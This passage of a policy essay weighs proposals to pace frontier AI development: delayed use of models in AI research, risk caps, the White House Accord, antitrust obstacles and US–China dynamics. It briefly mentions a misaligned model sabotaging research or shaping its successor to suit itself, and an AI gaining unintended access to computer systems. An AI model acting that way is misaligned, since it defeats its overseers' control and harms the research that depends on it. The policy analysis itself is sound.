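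The third option is a longer version of Amodei's wait. Developers could use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. In the worked example, this would increase the time for the three generations from 10.5 months to 16.5, assuming today's model is already old enough to use. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself.

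The fourth option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk each company creates, and the government might require each company to keep it below, for example, 1% per month. A company at that limit would create a risk of about 11% over a year, and five such companies would together create about 45% if their risks were independent. A government would therefore have to set the limit far lower, where assessors have even less evidence.

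Lifland and colleagues call this last option the best in theory but think it needs more preparation. Lifland now argues that it is too early to rely on it and prefers a cap on the compute that companies can use for AI research. Amodei considered such a cap in September but has since chosen capability thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer. His reason is sound, but thresholds require a regulator who can tell when a model is safe enough. A compute cap is cruder but much easier to check, so it is probably the better tool for the next few years.

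### The White House Accord

The US government's main response so far has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They include the five developers with the most compute and the leading designer of AI chips. It is encouraging for claim 5 that the main American parties to an agreement are so few.

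Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). So despite its name, the Accord covers ordinary frontier models and does not set rules for superintelligence in the sense used here.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the standards cover protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, as happened in July. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

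The Accord is not law, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to a summary of Newsweek's coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the time, officials were considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

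The planned incident hotline between the United States and China, which Amodei welcomed, is also modest. It would let one government warn the other about an AI incident, which could keep the other from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a government cannot report what its companies have not noticed, and OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face. Embedded evaluators required to report incidents would make the hotline more useful.

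Binding rules exist mainly in the states. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York has a similar measure, but neither limits the pace of development. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Senate Democrats are preparing an AI bill, but it would still need Trump's signature.

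| Plan | Status | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Request to the US government | Nothing yet; it asks for tools to limit speed |
| Amodei's September plan | Proposal, with the first step under way at Anthropic | How fast American and allied companies build |
| Amodei's November principles | Proposed law | How fast, though an agency could also stop a particular company's training run |
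| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary experiment | How fast Anthropic builds |
| OpenAI's November proposal | Proposal without enforcement | How capable models become |
| AI Futures Project's domestic options | Proposed law | How fast American companies build |
| Plan A | Proposed international agreement | How fast everyone builds |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | Neither who builds nor how fast |
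| US–China hotline | Agreed by the governments, in development | Neither who builds nor how fast |
| Export controls on chips | Law | Who builds, by holding back China |

Export controls are the only item in the table that mainly limits who can build, and Amodei wants to tighten them. He would pace the companies in democratic countries and try to keep everyone else from catching up.

### Regulatory capture and antitrust

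Amodei writes that Anthropic's calls for regulation have drawn accusations of regulatory capture, and the Trump adviser David Sacks also raised this concern in the dispute over Chinese open models. Parts of the November plan fit this charge because they would protect the largest companies. Audits and embedded evaluators would be a minor expense for Google but a serious one for a start-up approaching the frontier. The agency would need staff who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked at the companies it would regulate. Tighter export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

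The charge of regulatory capture does not fit other parts of Amodei's proposal well. The waiting period would slow the leading company most, because a company further behind would not have a model capable enough to trigger it. Companies that want to capture regulation usually ask for protection from lawsuits and a single federal standard to replace state laws, and Amodei argues against both. The charge is a good reason to look closely at who would run the agency, but it does not show that the rules are unnecessary.

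Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle to the second of Amodei's September steps. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to release better products more slowly looks a lot like that. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. The AI companies' motive would be much better, but courts have generally refused to accept a public benefit as an excuse for agreeing to compete less.

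At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The companies' lawyers would probably want to review any such talks beforehand, and an official's approval might not protect the companies from antitrust charges. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and it held that tacit approval from government employees would not have protected them.

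There are several ways round this. Each company can decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did. Congress can set the pace by law, so that companies don't need an agreement. It can also allow companies to cooperate under government supervision. During the Covid pandemic, the government used the Defense Production Act to give medical suppliers a defence against antitrust claims when they coordinated under its oversight. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The problem therefore looks solvable, but only with help from the government, which has so far preferred to let companies police themselves.

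### China and the American lead

By Amodei's own figures, the United States could gain little time by itself. According to Parekh, he puts American companies rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day wait would use up more than two thirds of a six-month lead, or about a third of a twelve-month one, assuming China did not slow down. Amodei hopes for a year or two, which is longer than the lead.

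He could get the extra time if export controls lengthened the lead, if China's developers slowed down because they had weaker American models to copy, or if China agreed to a slowdown. His plan relies on all three to some extent. Mowshowitz reports that he supports three export-control bills in Congress. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to include a mechanism for verifying their location, which inspectors could later use to check compliance with an agreement.

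Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States withholds chips and keeps its lead, and he says openly that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that pacing is a Cold War tactic meant to preserve American dominance. The Soviet Union had a similar suspicion about the Baruch Plan.

Export controls have not prevented all cooperation, since the two governments agreed on the hotline while the controls were in force. But a slowdown would require China to give up a good deal, whereas a hotline requires it to give up nothing, so China would probably want something in return. Access to chips is the most obvious thing to offer. Amodei's promise to maintain the controls therefore makes the third step of his plan harder to reach. The American pause Lifland proposes would be a much clearer signal of good faith, but it would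 put the American lead at risk if China failed to respond.

### Critics who want more

Some critics doubt that the companies mean it. Scientific American reports that Anthropic floated "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted this was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". A six-week delay and a 14-day wait are some evidence against his view, since the company lost time, but they are too small to settle the question.

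Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but thinks its best practices are still badly inadequate. He argues that Anthropic speeds up the race to superintelligence to improve everyone's standards, which is a bad trade if the improved standards would still be unsafe. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. That is a strong reply to the argument that Anthropic must stay at the front, although a company that fell far behind would presumably have much less influence.

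Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that a country might pause and later resume from a worse position, which he would consider a blunder. He prefers pacing because governments can adjust it as their confidence changes, but he complains that nobody has agreed on what it means. He expects governments to try pacing before long, perhaps after another incident, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

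The difference between pacing and a pause would depend on details that Amodei's outline for a law leaves to an agency. A 60-day wait would barely slow a developer whose models do little of its research. If the agency extended the wait to two years, researchers would be working with models several generations old, and Lifland would get much of the delay he wants.
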